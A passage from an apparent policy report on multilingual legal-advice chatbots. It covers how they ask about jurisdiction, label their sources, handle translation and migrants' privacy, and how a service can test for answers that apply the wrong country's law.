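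Dong and colleagues warn that asking too many questions frustrates users and erodes their trust. A less obvious objection comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions before seeing the assistant's advice, and the other half got the advice directly. In two of every three answers, the researchers had planted a recommendation that broke one of the stated requirements.

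People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reading the advice, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52 per cent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 per cent for the others. The effect was strongest when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60 per cent of those answers, compared with 43 per cent when the fault was elsewhere.

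This is a danger when an assistant asks about jurisdiction. If our worker tells the assistant that she works in Sri Lanka and it then answers from an Indian guide, she has more reason to believe the answer than if it had not asked. The experiment concerned shopping and travel, though, and its participants faced no consequences. Zheng and colleagues also measured a benefit in the same people, who accepted 76 per cent of the correct answers after questions and 61 per cent without them.

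Which questions the assistant asks matters more than how many. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask about the missing details that most affected the result. In 456 sessions with 76 people, it helped them match a reference picture more closely with fewer questions and in less time. Matching pictures is very different from answering questions about labour law, but the result supports asking one good question about jurisdiction and leaving out questions about preferences. The builder should also make the program check that its sources come from the country the user named, since the user is less likely to check.

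### When "Which country are you in?" is the wrong question

A Tamil-speaking nurse might live in Strasbourg, France, and drive to work at a German hospital every day. If she asked about maternity pay from home, her network address, phone number and honest answer about where she lives would all point to France, but German social security rules would apply.

The European Commission explains that within the EU and four neighbouring countries, only one country's social security law covers a person at a time. For someone who works in one country, it is normally that country's law. A worker whose employer posts her abroad for up to 24 months stays insured at home. Someone who works in several countries for one employer comes under the law of her country of residence if she does at least 25 per cent of her work there, and otherwise under the law of the country where the employer has its registered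 office. If the hospital moved our nurse to a French clinic for two of her five working days, French social security law would therefore cover her.

Global Workplace Insider (2025) reports that, under a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, only working time and pay count towards that share, which narrows what an assistant needs to ask. The useful question is "In which countries do you work, and for how much of the week?"

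The country whose rules apply to a person can vary by subject. The European Union's *Cross-border commuters* says people in the nurse's position are subject to the laws of both countries. German law governs most of her social security rights, and French law governs her property tax and residence formalities. The page also describes Rosita, who lives in Italy with three children and works in France. She was refused a discount train pass for large families because she does not live in France, but EU law entitles her to it. An assistant that stored "Italy" as her country and filtered every later search by it would miss this entitlement.

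An assistant advising someone about a posting also has to know when the posting starts, because the rules are changing. The Brussels Times' *EU updates rules on cross-border social security* (2026) reports that EU ministers adopted revised coordination rules on 28 September 2026, to take effect after publication. Under the new rules, a worker needs at least three months' insurance in her home country before a posting, according to the European Commission's *EU social security coordination*.

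Asylum seekers in transit have a similar problem with more at stake. A man in Serbia who hopes to join his brother in Germany may need Serbian rules on where he can sleep tonight, German rules on family reunion, and EU rules on which member state would examine his claim. Asking which country he is in would establish only that he needs the Serbian rules. The assistant should also ask what he is trying to do and whether he has already applied for asylum anywhere. His nationality may matter too, as it does in Turkey.

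In a federal country, knowing which country the user is in is not enough. Escher and colleagues print GPT-5.5's reply to someone who had shouted "I resign" and walked out. The reply begins "Assuming you're in California", although the user had not mentioned a state. The researchers work in California, so the model may have had some hint of their location, but a worker in Montana would need a different answer.

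A filter by state has to keep rules from every level of government that covers the user. If it keeps only passages labelled "Texas", it discards the federal Medicaid rules. Ford and colleagues fall back on EU law only when the search finds no national documents, so a question about Germany that retrieved one German strategy paper could miss an EU law that binds Germany. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* treats collections that span several levels of government as an open research problem.

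Different family laws can apply to people in the same town. Sri Lanka has long had a separate marriage and divorce law for Muslims, and a customary law called Thesavalamai affects the property of many Tamils from the north. India also has different marriage laws for different religious communities. If our worker asked about divorce, the assistant would need to know more than that her question concerns Sri Lanka. "Which law is named on your marriage certificate?" is a better question than "What is your religion?", which is intrusive and may mislead, because a person's beliefs need not match the law under which she married. Someone without the certificate may need a human adviser.

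### The risk of asking migrants where they are

Naming a country carries almost no risk for a worker with secure status, but a record of where someone without papers lives or works could help an immigration officer find her. Escher and colleagues explain that conversations with a chatbot lack the confidentiality that protects what people tell a lawyer. Their immigration lawyer objected to a chatbot response that offered to fill in a form and included questions about visa expiry, overstaying, arrests and past removals. The lawyer flagged this in only one conversation, but a text search found that responses from six other models included questions about whether the user or a relative had been deported.

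The same lawyers had complained that chatbots ask too little. The two complaints are compatible, since a lawyer who asks about an overstayed visa must keep the answer secret and a chatbot company does not have to. When the researchers added the user's location to their test questions, 21 of 23 models became more likely to give specific legal advice, by a median of 4.4 percentage points. A user who discloses a location can therefore get more of the kind of advice that these lawyers often found poor.

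The burden should also include the privacy risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that asking for a city and immigration status creates a one in 1,000 chance of exposure, and that she would value the harm at 1,000,000 minutes. That adds 1,000 minutes to the burden, twice the 500 that the answer about maternity leave was worth, so the assistant should not ask for those details. It can ask "Which country do you work in?" instead, because her answer would reveal far less and is enough for that question.

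Guessing her country silently is no safer for her than asking, because a phone number or network address can reveal her location without giving her a chance to decline. A careful service would use the signal to suggest a country, delete both the signal and her reply by the end of the conversation, and ask for a state or city only when the rule depends on it. If she prefers not to say, the assistant can give the Sri Lankan and Indian rules separately, label each with its country, and let her choose.

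## What should an answer say about where its information comes from?

An assistant can ask which country a user works in, search only documents labelled for that country, and still give her another country's rule, perhaps because a builder mislabelled a file. The answer is then her last chance to notice the error. To notice it, she needs some of the source provenance, which is the record of which authority issued a source, for which place, on what date and in which language. She also needs a scope statement, a sentence that names the place whose rules the answer describes and states any assumptions made about her.

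### What belongs in the record

The table shows a record for the page on which Sri Lanka's Department of Labour describes maternity leave. The checking date is invented.

| What the user needs | Entry for the maternity answer | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Place and level of government | Sri Lanka, national | Corpus record |
| Issuing body | Department of Labour | Corpus record |
| Title in the original language | "Child Labour", section "Maternity Benefits" | Corpus record |
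| Date and status | Official guidance, undated; checked 1 December 2026 | Corpus record and download log |
| Machine-translated steps | Question into English, answer into Tamil | The program's log |
| Assumptions about the user | Works in Sri Lanka (her reply), for a private employer (assumed) | Conversation log and the service's settings |
| Stated or inferred | The page states both lengths of leave | A separate check of the answer against the passage |

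The title should stay in its original language, with a translation beside it, because a labour officer would look for the original words. The record also needs the section heading, because a title alone can mislead. Someone who asked about maternity leave and saw only "Child Labour" would think the assistant had opened the wrong page.

An answer should give its source's legal status as well as its date. The Government of Sri Lanka's *Shop and Office Employees (Regulation of Employment and Remuneration) (Amendment) Bill* (2018) looks much like law because it has an issue date, the name of the ministry behind it and a statement of its legal effect, which includes seventy days' leave after a live birth. But a bill is only a proposal, which Parliament can change or reject, and a label that gave only "Sri Lanka, 2018" would not show that the source is a bill.

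The issuing body matters most when sources disagree. The questions and answers at the end of De Saram's article give 84 working days of leave even under the Maternity Benefits Ordinance. The Department gives 12 weeks, and WageIndicator counts non-working days as part of those weeks. An estate worker can't determine which figure is right herself, but a labour officer who sees that the longer one came from a law firm's article would know to check it.

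Even when the assistant has identified the right country, it may still be making assumptions about the user. The Daily Mirror's *Are Sri Lanka’s Maternity Laws Opening Doors for Working Women?* explains that the Ordinance covers women who work in a trade, broadly understood, while a separate code and circulars cover women officers in the public service and state universities. If the assistant has assumed that the user works for a private employer, it has to say so in the answer.

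The last row of the table separates what a source states from what the model worked out. The Department states "84 working days". If the answer gives "14 weeks", the model has calculated that figure using a six-day working week with no public holidays. The answer can still include the figure if it is labelled as a calculation.

### Why the label should come from the record

A language model may call an Indian rule Sri Lankan because the question mentions Sri Lanka, much as models misattributed court decisions in the Canadian and Australian tests. In CrossLex, citations often differed from the answer key even when the conclusion was right. The dates a model gives are also unreliable, since its training text may contain several versions of a law.

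A program can avoid relying on the model for these details:

1. When a builder adds a document, a person checks its place, issuer, title, date and status. The program gives the document a number, which every passage cut from it keeps.
2. The model receives the passages with their numbers and puts a number after each sentence of its answer.
3. The program confirms that it supplied a passage with that number and looks up the record.
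4. If the rules in that document do not cover the user, the program withholds the answer.
5. Otherwise, the program copies the place, issuer and date from the record into the label.

The model never has to write "Sri Lanka". A mistake in the record would still produce a wrong label, but the same one every time, and one correction would fix it.

None of this proves that the cited passage supports the sentence. A model that had both countries' documents could take the figure of 26 weeks from the Indian guide but cite the Sri Lankan page. Removing foreign passages before the model writes makes this much less likely. A second program can also compare each sentence with the passage it cites, and the service would use the result to fill in the last row of the table.

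### How to protect the label from translation

The safest method is for the program to translate the answer first and then add the label, so that the label never goes through the return translation. A person writes the Tamil wording for "Country", "Issued by", "Checked on" and "Translated by computer" once, and a fixed list supplies the Tamil names of countries. Instructions that forbid a model to mention its passages, like those in the Arabic-English experiment, would then do little harm, because the label does not depend on what the model writes.

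A separate line such as "Country: Sri Lanka" also suits Tamil grammar, because the name needs no ending there. Tamil adds endings to nouns, so "in Sri Lanka" is a single word, and a program that inserted the bare name into a sentence would often produce ungrammatical Tamil.

Protecting a country name inside the answer is harder. The program can compare any country names in the Tamil text with the record. If they don't match, it can request a new translation or use a prepared answer. Important quantities need protecting too. A service could store the Tamil for "84 working days" as one phrase and insert it whole, so that it is never mistranslated as "84 days".

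### Three answers to the maternity question

The following are English versions of messages that our worker would receive in Tamil. In the first, the assistant has used Indian law without mentioning it:

> You can take 26 weeks of paid maternity leave if you worked at least 80 days in the 12 months before your due date.

The source for this answer could be good. India's Press Information Bureau lists the 26 weeks, and the Free Press Journal's *New labour codes offer enhanced maternity support equal pay flexibility in workplace* reports the 80-day condition. The condition makes the answer more convincing, since a woman who has worked on the same estate for years would see that she meets it.

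The second answer has a scope statement:

> **Country: Sri Lanka.** You told this service that you work in Sri Lanka. If you work on an estate, in a factory or in another trade, you get 12 weeks of leave for a live birth. If you work in a shop or office, you get 84 working days. Government staff have different rules.
>
> Source: Department of Labour, Sri Lanka, "Child Labour" page, section "Maternity Benefits". Undated; checked 1 December 2026. A computer translated your question into English and this answer into Tamil.

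The answer gives the country before the number, because someone who reads "12 weeks" first may stop there. It describes the two groups by where people work, since few workers know which statute covers them. It cites the page that the assistant retrieved rather than the Ordinance, because citing the Ordinance would suggest that the assistant had read the law itself.

The service should send the third answer when the search finds no Sri Lankan source:

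> This service has no Sri Lankan document on maternity leave. You may still have a right to leave and pay. Ask the Department of Labour or your union before you agree to any dates or to unpaid leave.

The second sentence is there because she could easily misread "no rule found" as "no right to leave". The third tells her where to go next, and a real service would add a telephone number.

This refusal leaves out the Indian figure of 26 weeks, though a builder might think some information is better than none. The figure would not help the user understand her own rights, and she may remember it after she has forgotten which country it applies to. If she had declined to name her country, there would be a better reason to include it, because either rule could apply to her.

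The program should determine when to refuse, using a simple test such as whether any passage passes the country filter and meets the minimum score. It can then send wording that a Tamil speaker has already checked. If refusal is left to the model, it may use the Indian guide to answer instead of refusing.

### A voice message for someone who cannot read

A listener can't glance back at a label, and she can't open a link to a page she is unable to read. The spoken version has to put the country in the same sentence as the number:

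> This is an automated service. In Sri Lanka, estate and factory workers get twelve weeks off for a live birth. Shop and office workers get more. This information comes from the Labour Department. If you work in another country, you can say "another country".

That is about 40 words, or 20 seconds of speech. It leaves out the title, the date and the translation steps because they would make the message so long that the country would be easy to miss. The service can send those details as text under the voice note. She can't read the text, but she can forward it to her daughter or show it to a union officer.

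The last sentence gives the housekeeper in Kuwait something to do if the country is wrong. "This information applies to Sri Lanka only" would be just as accurate, but it would leave her with no next step. For the fixed parts, especially the country names, a recording by a Tamil speaker would be safer than synthetic speech. No published study appears to have tested spoken statements about which country an answer covers, so the wording is a guess that a service should try out with a few users first.

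### Correct answers that no source supported

A label is only useful if the assistant took the answer from the source it names. Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, were the first to measure this for systems that work across languages. They tested CORA, which searched Wikipedia in many languages and wrote a short answer in the language of the question. Three people judged whether each retrieved passage supported the answer. The table gives the percentages of answers that were supported.

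| Language | Correct answers, any retrieved passage | All answers, any retrieved passage | All answers, top-ranked passage | All answers, passage picked by a checking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 67.3 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 39.2 |
| Finnish | 80.4 | 50.9 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| Japanese | 53.1 | 37.3 | 11.8 | 29.1 |
| Russian | 67.5 | 40.9 | 27.5 | 39.6 |
| Telugu | 93.1 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 30.3 |

"Correct" here means the answer exactly matched the answer key. In Japanese, almost half of these correct answers had no support in anything CORA had retrieved. Some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and others contained information that wasn't in the passage. When asked in Bengali for the mother tongue of the Marma people, CORA correctly answered "Burmese", but the passage described the Burmese language without mentioning the Marma. The model probably learned the connection in training or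 guessed it.

The fourth column matters more in practice, because it shows that in every language, a builder who displayed the top-ranked passage as "the source" would in most cases have shown one that did not support the answer. Using a checking model to pick the passage it judged to support the answer best raised the average share of answers shown with a supporting passage from 25.8 to 36.8 per cent. Always picking a supporting passage where one existed would have raised it to 41.3 per cent.

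As an automatic check, a version of Google's PaLM 2 tuned on 250 of the human judgments agreed with people in 92 to 96 per cent of cases. But simply looking for the words of the answer in the passage already matched their judgments in 86 to 90 per cent, so the gain from the tuned model is smaller than its score suggests.

CORA is a small, very old research system, and current assistants are likely to do much better. At most 4 per cent of its answers depended on English passages alone, so the test is also weak evidence about an assistant that searches only in English. The Indian answer would also pass this kind of check, because the Indian statute supports it.

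### Whether people use sources, or only trust them

Most people do not open source links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked a source in Google's AI summary about 1 per cent of the time. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches with a summary and 15 per cent of those without one. Many of these searches were presumably trivial, and someone planning for a birth may take more care.

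People click few references even when they have a reason to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. With ChatGPT, which did best, the students moved the cursor over about 22 per cent of the references and clicked about 12 per cent. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, but He and Liu (2026) found much the same with 372 people in *Seeing to Think?*.

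He and Liu showed participants a video on how to open a chatbot's sources, then had them write a short essay with the chatbot's help and cite at least four sources. Even so, people clicked through to read a source less than once per round of conversation. They were far more willing to look at a card with the source's title, web domain and an excerpt. Participants whose cards stayed in a sidebar moved the cursor over them 33 times on average. The four layouts tested made no detectable difference to how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they found it. A public service should therefore show the source's country where people can see it without clicking.

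People's own accounts of how often they check are more favourable. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95 per cent said they checked answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. Only 14 people said they checked every answer. These results are compatible with the click counts, since someone who opens one link a month can truthfully say she sometimes checks.

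Links also make people trust an answer more. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers to a representative sample of American adults (4,927 in the whole experiment) and found that invented or broken references raised trust as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. It varied by subject and was not statistically significant for six of the nine questions, including those on healthcare and vaccines.

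*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations increased trust in answers. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though some may have checked because they already had doubts.

A link to the Indian statute could therefore make the wrong answer more persuasive to our worker. She would see that there is a source, but probably never find out that it is Indian.

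A confidence score would be a poor substitute for naming the country, because a model can be very confident about the wrong country's law, such as India's. Users also interpret scores differently. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of it that was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In the team's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels had only a small effect on how people saw the chatbot, and that effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

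None of these studies tested a plain statement such as "This is the rule in India", so we don't know how many people would notice one and reject the answer. A country name is easier to use than a link because the reader only has to compare it with the country she works in. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving Tamil-speaking workers in Sri Lanka the Indian answer, with and without that statement, and asking what they would do next.

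### Three objections to labels

The complaint that labels shift the work of checking from the service to the user is fair when a ministry prints "Please verify this information" under every answer, because the user has less time and fewer documents than the ministry. In a good label, the ministry asks her to check only what she knows better than it does, such as whether she works in Sri Lanka and whether she works in a shop. She can't be expected to know whether a 2018 amendment is still in force. If the program has "Sri Lanka" from her and "India" from the record, it should withhold the answer, because even an honest label is not enough.

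A Tamil reader who cannot read the source's language can still check its country, issuer and date if the label gives them in Tamil. She can't check the wording herself, but the service can show the relevant sentence in the original with a translation underneath. Muller and colleagues give some reason to think this works. They had people judge the same passages in English and in the user's language, reviewed the disagreements by hand, and found none caused by a translation error. Those were short factual answers, however, and legal terms are harder to translate.

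If an official text exists in her language, as it does for the Parliament of Sri Lanka's 2018 amendment, the service should link to it. An Act's number and section numbers should be the same in each language, so a citation like "Act No. 15 of 2018, section 4" is useful at a labour office, whichever language the officer reads.

The hardest objection to answer is that a wrong label is worse than none. If the record calls an Indian guide Sri Lankan, the label removes any doubt a user in Sri Lanka might have had about the answer. A wrong label can also make her reject a correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service sends 1,000 answers to people in Sri Lanka and 50 of them rest on Indian law. If 2 per cent of labels name the wrong country of the two, the labels will expose 49 of the Indian answers and make 19 of the 950 correct ones look Indian, which does more good than harm.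 If 5 per cent are wrong, the labels will expose about 48 Indian answers and discredit about 48 correct ones, so the benefit is gone.

In general, if rejecting a correct answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, then

labels help if: share of wrong labels < share of wrong-country answers

This holds however many readers notice the label, because it doesn't affect those who ignore it. The calculation assumes that label errors are equally common among right and wrong answers. That is optimistic, since a wrong label may be the reason the filter let the Indian guide through. On the other hand, a reader who rejects a correct answer usually only has to ask a second question. The calculation also leaves out the extra trust that a wrong label creates. A service with few wrong-country answers therefore needs very accurate labels, and it should print "country not recorded" when the country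 is unknown.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but its transparency rules do not require them to name the jurisdiction of a source. These rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list public-service chatbots among the systems that must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

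Parts of the guidelines would also suit a scope statement. Under the guidelines, a telephone or voice assistant should make a spoken statement at the start, and a tone alone is not enough. Legal assistance, health advice and conversations with people of lower literacy are likely to need periodic reminders. A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions does not count. The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission approved their content in July 2026, but they were to apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions existed.

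Article 50 also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text. According to Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements*, this duty has been postponed to 2 December 2026. The guidelines exempt AI translations, which they treat as minor alterations that keep the meaning, but not AI summaries. So an answer composed from several passages would need the mark, but one that only translates a government page would not. The mark is meant for detection software and would not show our worker whether an answer relates to Sri Lanka or India.

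A further duty covers AI text on matters of public interest, but only if someone publishes it. Under the guidelines, a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it does not count as published. A private answer about maternity leave would presumably fall outside the duty for the same reason.

American health-care rules address the translation problem more directly. The federal regulation, as published in the eCFR, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations used by a covered health programme when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex or technical language. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the US health department has told organisations to have critical documents reviewed "as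 soon as practicable". Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services* adds that states have their own disclosure and review requirements, which vary.

Human review is hard to combine with a chatbot that replies in seconds. A clinic could have a translator approve a set of prepared answers and scope statements in advance, and send any other question about someone's benefits to staff. The rule covers health programmes, so it would not apply to a labour department's chatbot in the United States or Sri Lanka.

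The review would not reliably catch a wrong-country answer either, because an accurate translation of an Indian rule would pass it. None of these European or American rules requires an assistant to name the country whose law it describes. For now, a service that wants its answers to name the country has to write that requirement into its own specification or its contract with the builder.

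## How can a service measure wrong-country answers?

The best-known multilingual question-answering tests rarely reveal wrong-country answers, mainly because their designers preferred questions with the same answer everywhere. A service that wants to count wrong-country answers has to write its own test.

### Why common tests miss the error

For *MKQA*, Longpre, Lu and Daiber (2020) took 10,000 questions from real English-language searches and had people translate them into 25 more languages. They wanted every version of a question to have the same answer so that they could compare languages fairly. For example, the answer to "who produces the most pistachios in the world" is Iran in every language, so an assistant that assumes every user is American can still get it right.

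Longpre and colleagues checked about 1 per cent of the data and estimated that place or culture made fewer than 4 per cent of the answers wrong. In one case, a television programme had eight seasons in English but five in its German version. Roh, Ju and Lee (2025), in *XLQA*, reused 3,000 questions from MKQA and similar sets and found local differences in the answers to 2,356 of them (79 per cent). For instance, someone who asks in Korean how long the Twin Towers took to build may mean the LG Twin Towers in South Korea. The 79 per cent figure is probably too high for ordinary questions, because they prompted a model to give local answers and counted a question if the answer differed in even one language.

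MKQA may favour models that lean towards American answers. *MIA 2022 Shared Task* (2022), a report on a competition that used MKQA, describes the dataset's answers as American-centric.

*XOR QA* (Asai, Kasai and colleagues, 2020) instead used questions written by native speakers of seven languages. Its test, XOR-TyDi QA, includes questions such as what the average wage is in the Russian city of Krasnodar. When Wikipedia had no answer in the speaker's language, translators put the question into English, other workers searched English Wikipedia, and translators translated the answer back. This part of the answer key was therefore produced the same way a translate-retrieve-translate assistant produces its answers, and it lacks whatever English Wikipedia lacks. For example, Telugu speakers often asked for a local district's postal code, which English Wikipedia typically does not give. The scoring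 also left out questions without an answer, so an assistant got no credit for declining to answer.

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) comes closest to measuring wrong-country answers. Zhang and Choi collected English questions whose answers depend on place or date. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1996 for Nigeria and 1959 for the United States. They scored each reply to a question that depended on place twice, against the answer for the intended place and against the answers for all the places on record.

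When the question named the place, 25.0 per cent of a search-based model's replies matched the intended answer and 30.7 per cent matched any recorded answer, so 5.7 per cent were correct only for somewhere else. When the question did not name the place, the figures were 6.1 and 22.6 per cent, so 16.5 per cent were correct only for somewhere else. Any replies that were correct for places with no recorded answer would raise both shares.

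All three tests are outdated as measures of what models can do, although researchers still use their questions. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025), for example, used both MKQA and XOR-TyDi QA. LocQA, from Mor-Lan and colleagues, is newer, but it tests models without giving them documents. A public service can still copy SituatedQA's double scoring.

### Test cases that can reveal it

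Each test case needs a description of an imagined user, including where she works, even if her question leaves this out. It also needs the correct rule and the foreign rule that the assistant is most likely to give. *MAPLE* (2026) takes a similar approach to questions about local news. The question omits the country, and reviewers check one answer for a target country and another for a contrasting one. For our worker, the contrasting answer could be India's 26 weeks. To detect an American answer, the question has to ask about pay, because 12 weeks fits both her country and the United States.

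The simplest test is to change only the place named in a question. The service asks the assistant, "I work in Sri Lanka. How much maternity leave do I get?", then repeats the question with Tamil Nadu, with Singapore and with no place. If the answer is always 26 weeks, naming the place has no effect.

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested models from late 2024 on 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, setting each in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and removing words that gave away the original location, such as "DMV", the American office for driving licences. Two lawyers compared the models' summaries with the laws cited, and found errors in 45 per cent of cases for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney. They did not record whether an error came from another country's law. Every answer that cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, Sydney's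 state, contained an error, compared with 39 per cent of those that cited Australia's national employment law. A service should therefore test state and provincial rules as well as national ones.

Distant countries make the test too easy, so a Tamil service should include Sri Lanka and Tamil Nadu, and a German one should include Austria and Germany. Most of the questions should be ones on which the neighbours' rules differ. A few questions with the same answer in both places would show whether the assistant asks which country applies when it doesn't need to know.

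The service also needs to know what happens when the right document is missing. It can remove the Sri Lankan documents on maternity leave, keep the Indian guide, and ask again. The assistant should now decline to answer. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an assistant for research groups and tested it with 50 questions, on the full collection and on a copy without the 49 papers that held the answers. The team switched off web access and checked before every run that the papers were gone. Even so, the test was invalid until someone noticed that the copy lacked a newer search index.

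*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) shows that a test can mislabel questions as unanswerable when other documents still contain the answer. For example, if a law firm's article on Sri Lankan leave remains in the corpus, an assistant that answers from it has not made a jurisdiction error.

A model may also have learned the rule in training. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. The comparison system declined to answer 77 per cent of the time, gave an unsupported wrong answer 13 per cent of the time, and gave the correct answer in the remaining 10 per cent or so of cases. A public service should record correct but unsourced answers separately, because the user cannot check them against a source.

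To measure the effect of the pivot language, the service can send each question once in Tamil and once in English translation, with the same documents, model and instructions. Asai and colleagues also tested professional translation, which helps to separate bad translation from other causes. Their search found the answer for 72.1 per cent of questions with human translation, 67.2 per cent with Google's, and 48.0 per cent with no translation. The test favoured translation because all the answers were in English Wikipedia. But for Telugu, the search found the answer for only 22.7 per cent of questions with the team's own weaker translator, compared with 44.9 per cent with no translation.

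Comparing the two routes question by question works best. In an invented example of 200 pairs of answers, the English route alone gives a wrong-country answer in 14 pairs, and the Tamil route alone does so in four. If both routes were equally prone to the error, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time.

Finally, a bilingual reviewer has to read the Tamil answer the user would receive. She should see only the Tamil at first and write down which country's rules it seems to describe, then look at the English draft and the source. If she mistakes an Indian rule for a Sri Lankan one, a user probably would too.

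Translating the answer back into English by machine is a weaker check. Roh and colleagues used this method to discard 10.8 per cent of their translated items, many because of culture-specific terms. But a program could turn a vague Tamil phrase back into "Family and Medical Leave Act", a name the Tamil reader never saw.

### Four rates from 200 replies

A service can summarise the results with four rates:

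wrong-jurisdiction rate = answers that use the wrong jurisdiction's rules / all answers that state a rule

silent mismatch rate = wrong-jurisdiction answers that name no place / all answers that state a rule

false scope rate = scope statements that name the wrong origin for the rules / all scope statements

unnecessary question rate = questions about place in cases that needed none / all cases that needed none

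The next table gives invented results for 200 test cases. In 120 of them, the assistant did not need to ask about place, because the user had already named it or the answer was the same everywhere.

| Reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Right jurisdiction's rules, correctly labelled | 120 |
| Right jurisdiction's rules, no place named | 16 |
| Right jurisdiction's rules, labelled as another's | 2 |
| Wrong jurisdiction's rules, correctly labelled | 6 |
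| Wrong jurisdiction's rules, no place named | 10 |
| Wrong jurisdiction's rules, labelled as the user's | 4 |
| Necessary question about place | 24 |
| Unnecessary question about place | 8 |
| Declined to answer | 10 |

Of the 158 answers in the first six rows that state a rule, 20 use a rule from the wrong jurisdiction, so the wrong-jurisdiction rate is 12.7 per cent. Ten of the 20 name no place, which gives a silent mismatch rate of 10/158, or 6.3 per cent. Of the 132 answers with a scope statement, six misstate where the rule comes from (4.5 per cent). The assistant asked an unnecessary question in eight of 120 cases (6.7 per cent).

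A builder could improve one rate while making the service worse. If the program labelled every answer with the user's own country, the silent mismatch rate would fall to zero, but all 20 wrong answers would carry a false label and the false scope rate would rise to 12.7 per cent. An assistant that declined every question would make no errors, so the service should also publish the number of refusals. It should also report how often the assistant failed to ask about place when it needed to. Here it asked in only 24 of the 80 cases that needed it.

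### What 300 answers without an error prove

Suppose a service runs 300 independent cases and finds no wrong-country answers. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the test therefore just rules out a rate of 1 per cent or more, but the true rate could still be only slightly lower, such as 0.9 per cent. The general formula for n cases without an error is:

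highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A service that answers 50,000 questions a year could pass this test and still give about 500 wrong-country answers. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 cases are 30 questions each worded ten ways, and the wording makes little difference, they provide little more information than 30 cases would, and the limit is close to 10 per cent. The limit is also higher for small groups. If only 15 of the 300 cases concern Sri Lanka, the true rate for Sri Lankan users could be as high as 18 per cent.

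When a test does find errors, the service should publish a range for the error rate. For the 20 errors in 158 answers above, the Wilson interval, a standard method, gives 8 to 19 per cent. That range applies only to the test set, which is deliberately hard because it is full of neighbouring countries and missing documents. A service that wants to know its everyday error rate also needs to test a random sample of real questions.

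### Who should judge the answers?

An automatic judge can assess thousands of answers cheaply, but its verdict may depend on the language. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three such judges on three models' answers to 30 asylum scenarios, each written in both English and Farsi. The judges marked every answer against a written policy, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. The two versions meant the same, so the verdicts should have matched.

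| Judge | What counted as a changed verdict | Changes per 60 answers, by answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Glider | At least 2 points on a five-point scale | 22 to 32 |
| FlowJudge | At least 2 points on a five-point scale | 0 to 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | Pass became fail, or the reverse | 6 to 13, average of three runs |

FlowJudge may look the most reliable only because it gave nearly every answer a high score. It gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of 4.7 out of 5, while a bilingual researcher gave them 3.55. For Mistral Small's English answers, the gap was only 0.43 points. Some of Glider's changes may be random, since the team ran it only once. The only human marker was one of the study's authors.

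The judges' explanations contained errors that matter for jurisdiction. One of Glider's explanations treated the user as Syrian, although the prompt gave no nationality. In another scenario, an Iranian in Milan asked how long he had to appeal against the rejection of his asylum claim. The models gave periods of around 15 and 30 days, and their answers differed between English and Farsi. FlowJudge described such an answer as factual and "fully compliant", although it could not look up Italian law.

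A stronger judge with access to the law would probably do better. But Wang and Suresh had people label the assumed country because an automatic judge could have the same default as the models it judged. Checking an answer against its source is not enough either, since a faithful copy of the Indian guide would pass.

Human reviewers need to know the local system as well as the language. A Tamil-speaking lawyer from Chennai might approve 26 weeks because it is correct where she practises. A Sri Lankan labour officer who reads only Sinhala and English would recognise the wrong rule in the English draft, but could not tell that the Tamil answer said "84 days" instead of "84 working days". If nobody knows both the system and the language, the service should pair two reviewers. For refugees, one of them should also know which offices are unsafe to contact, a danger Taraaz identified in its humanitarian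 evaluation.

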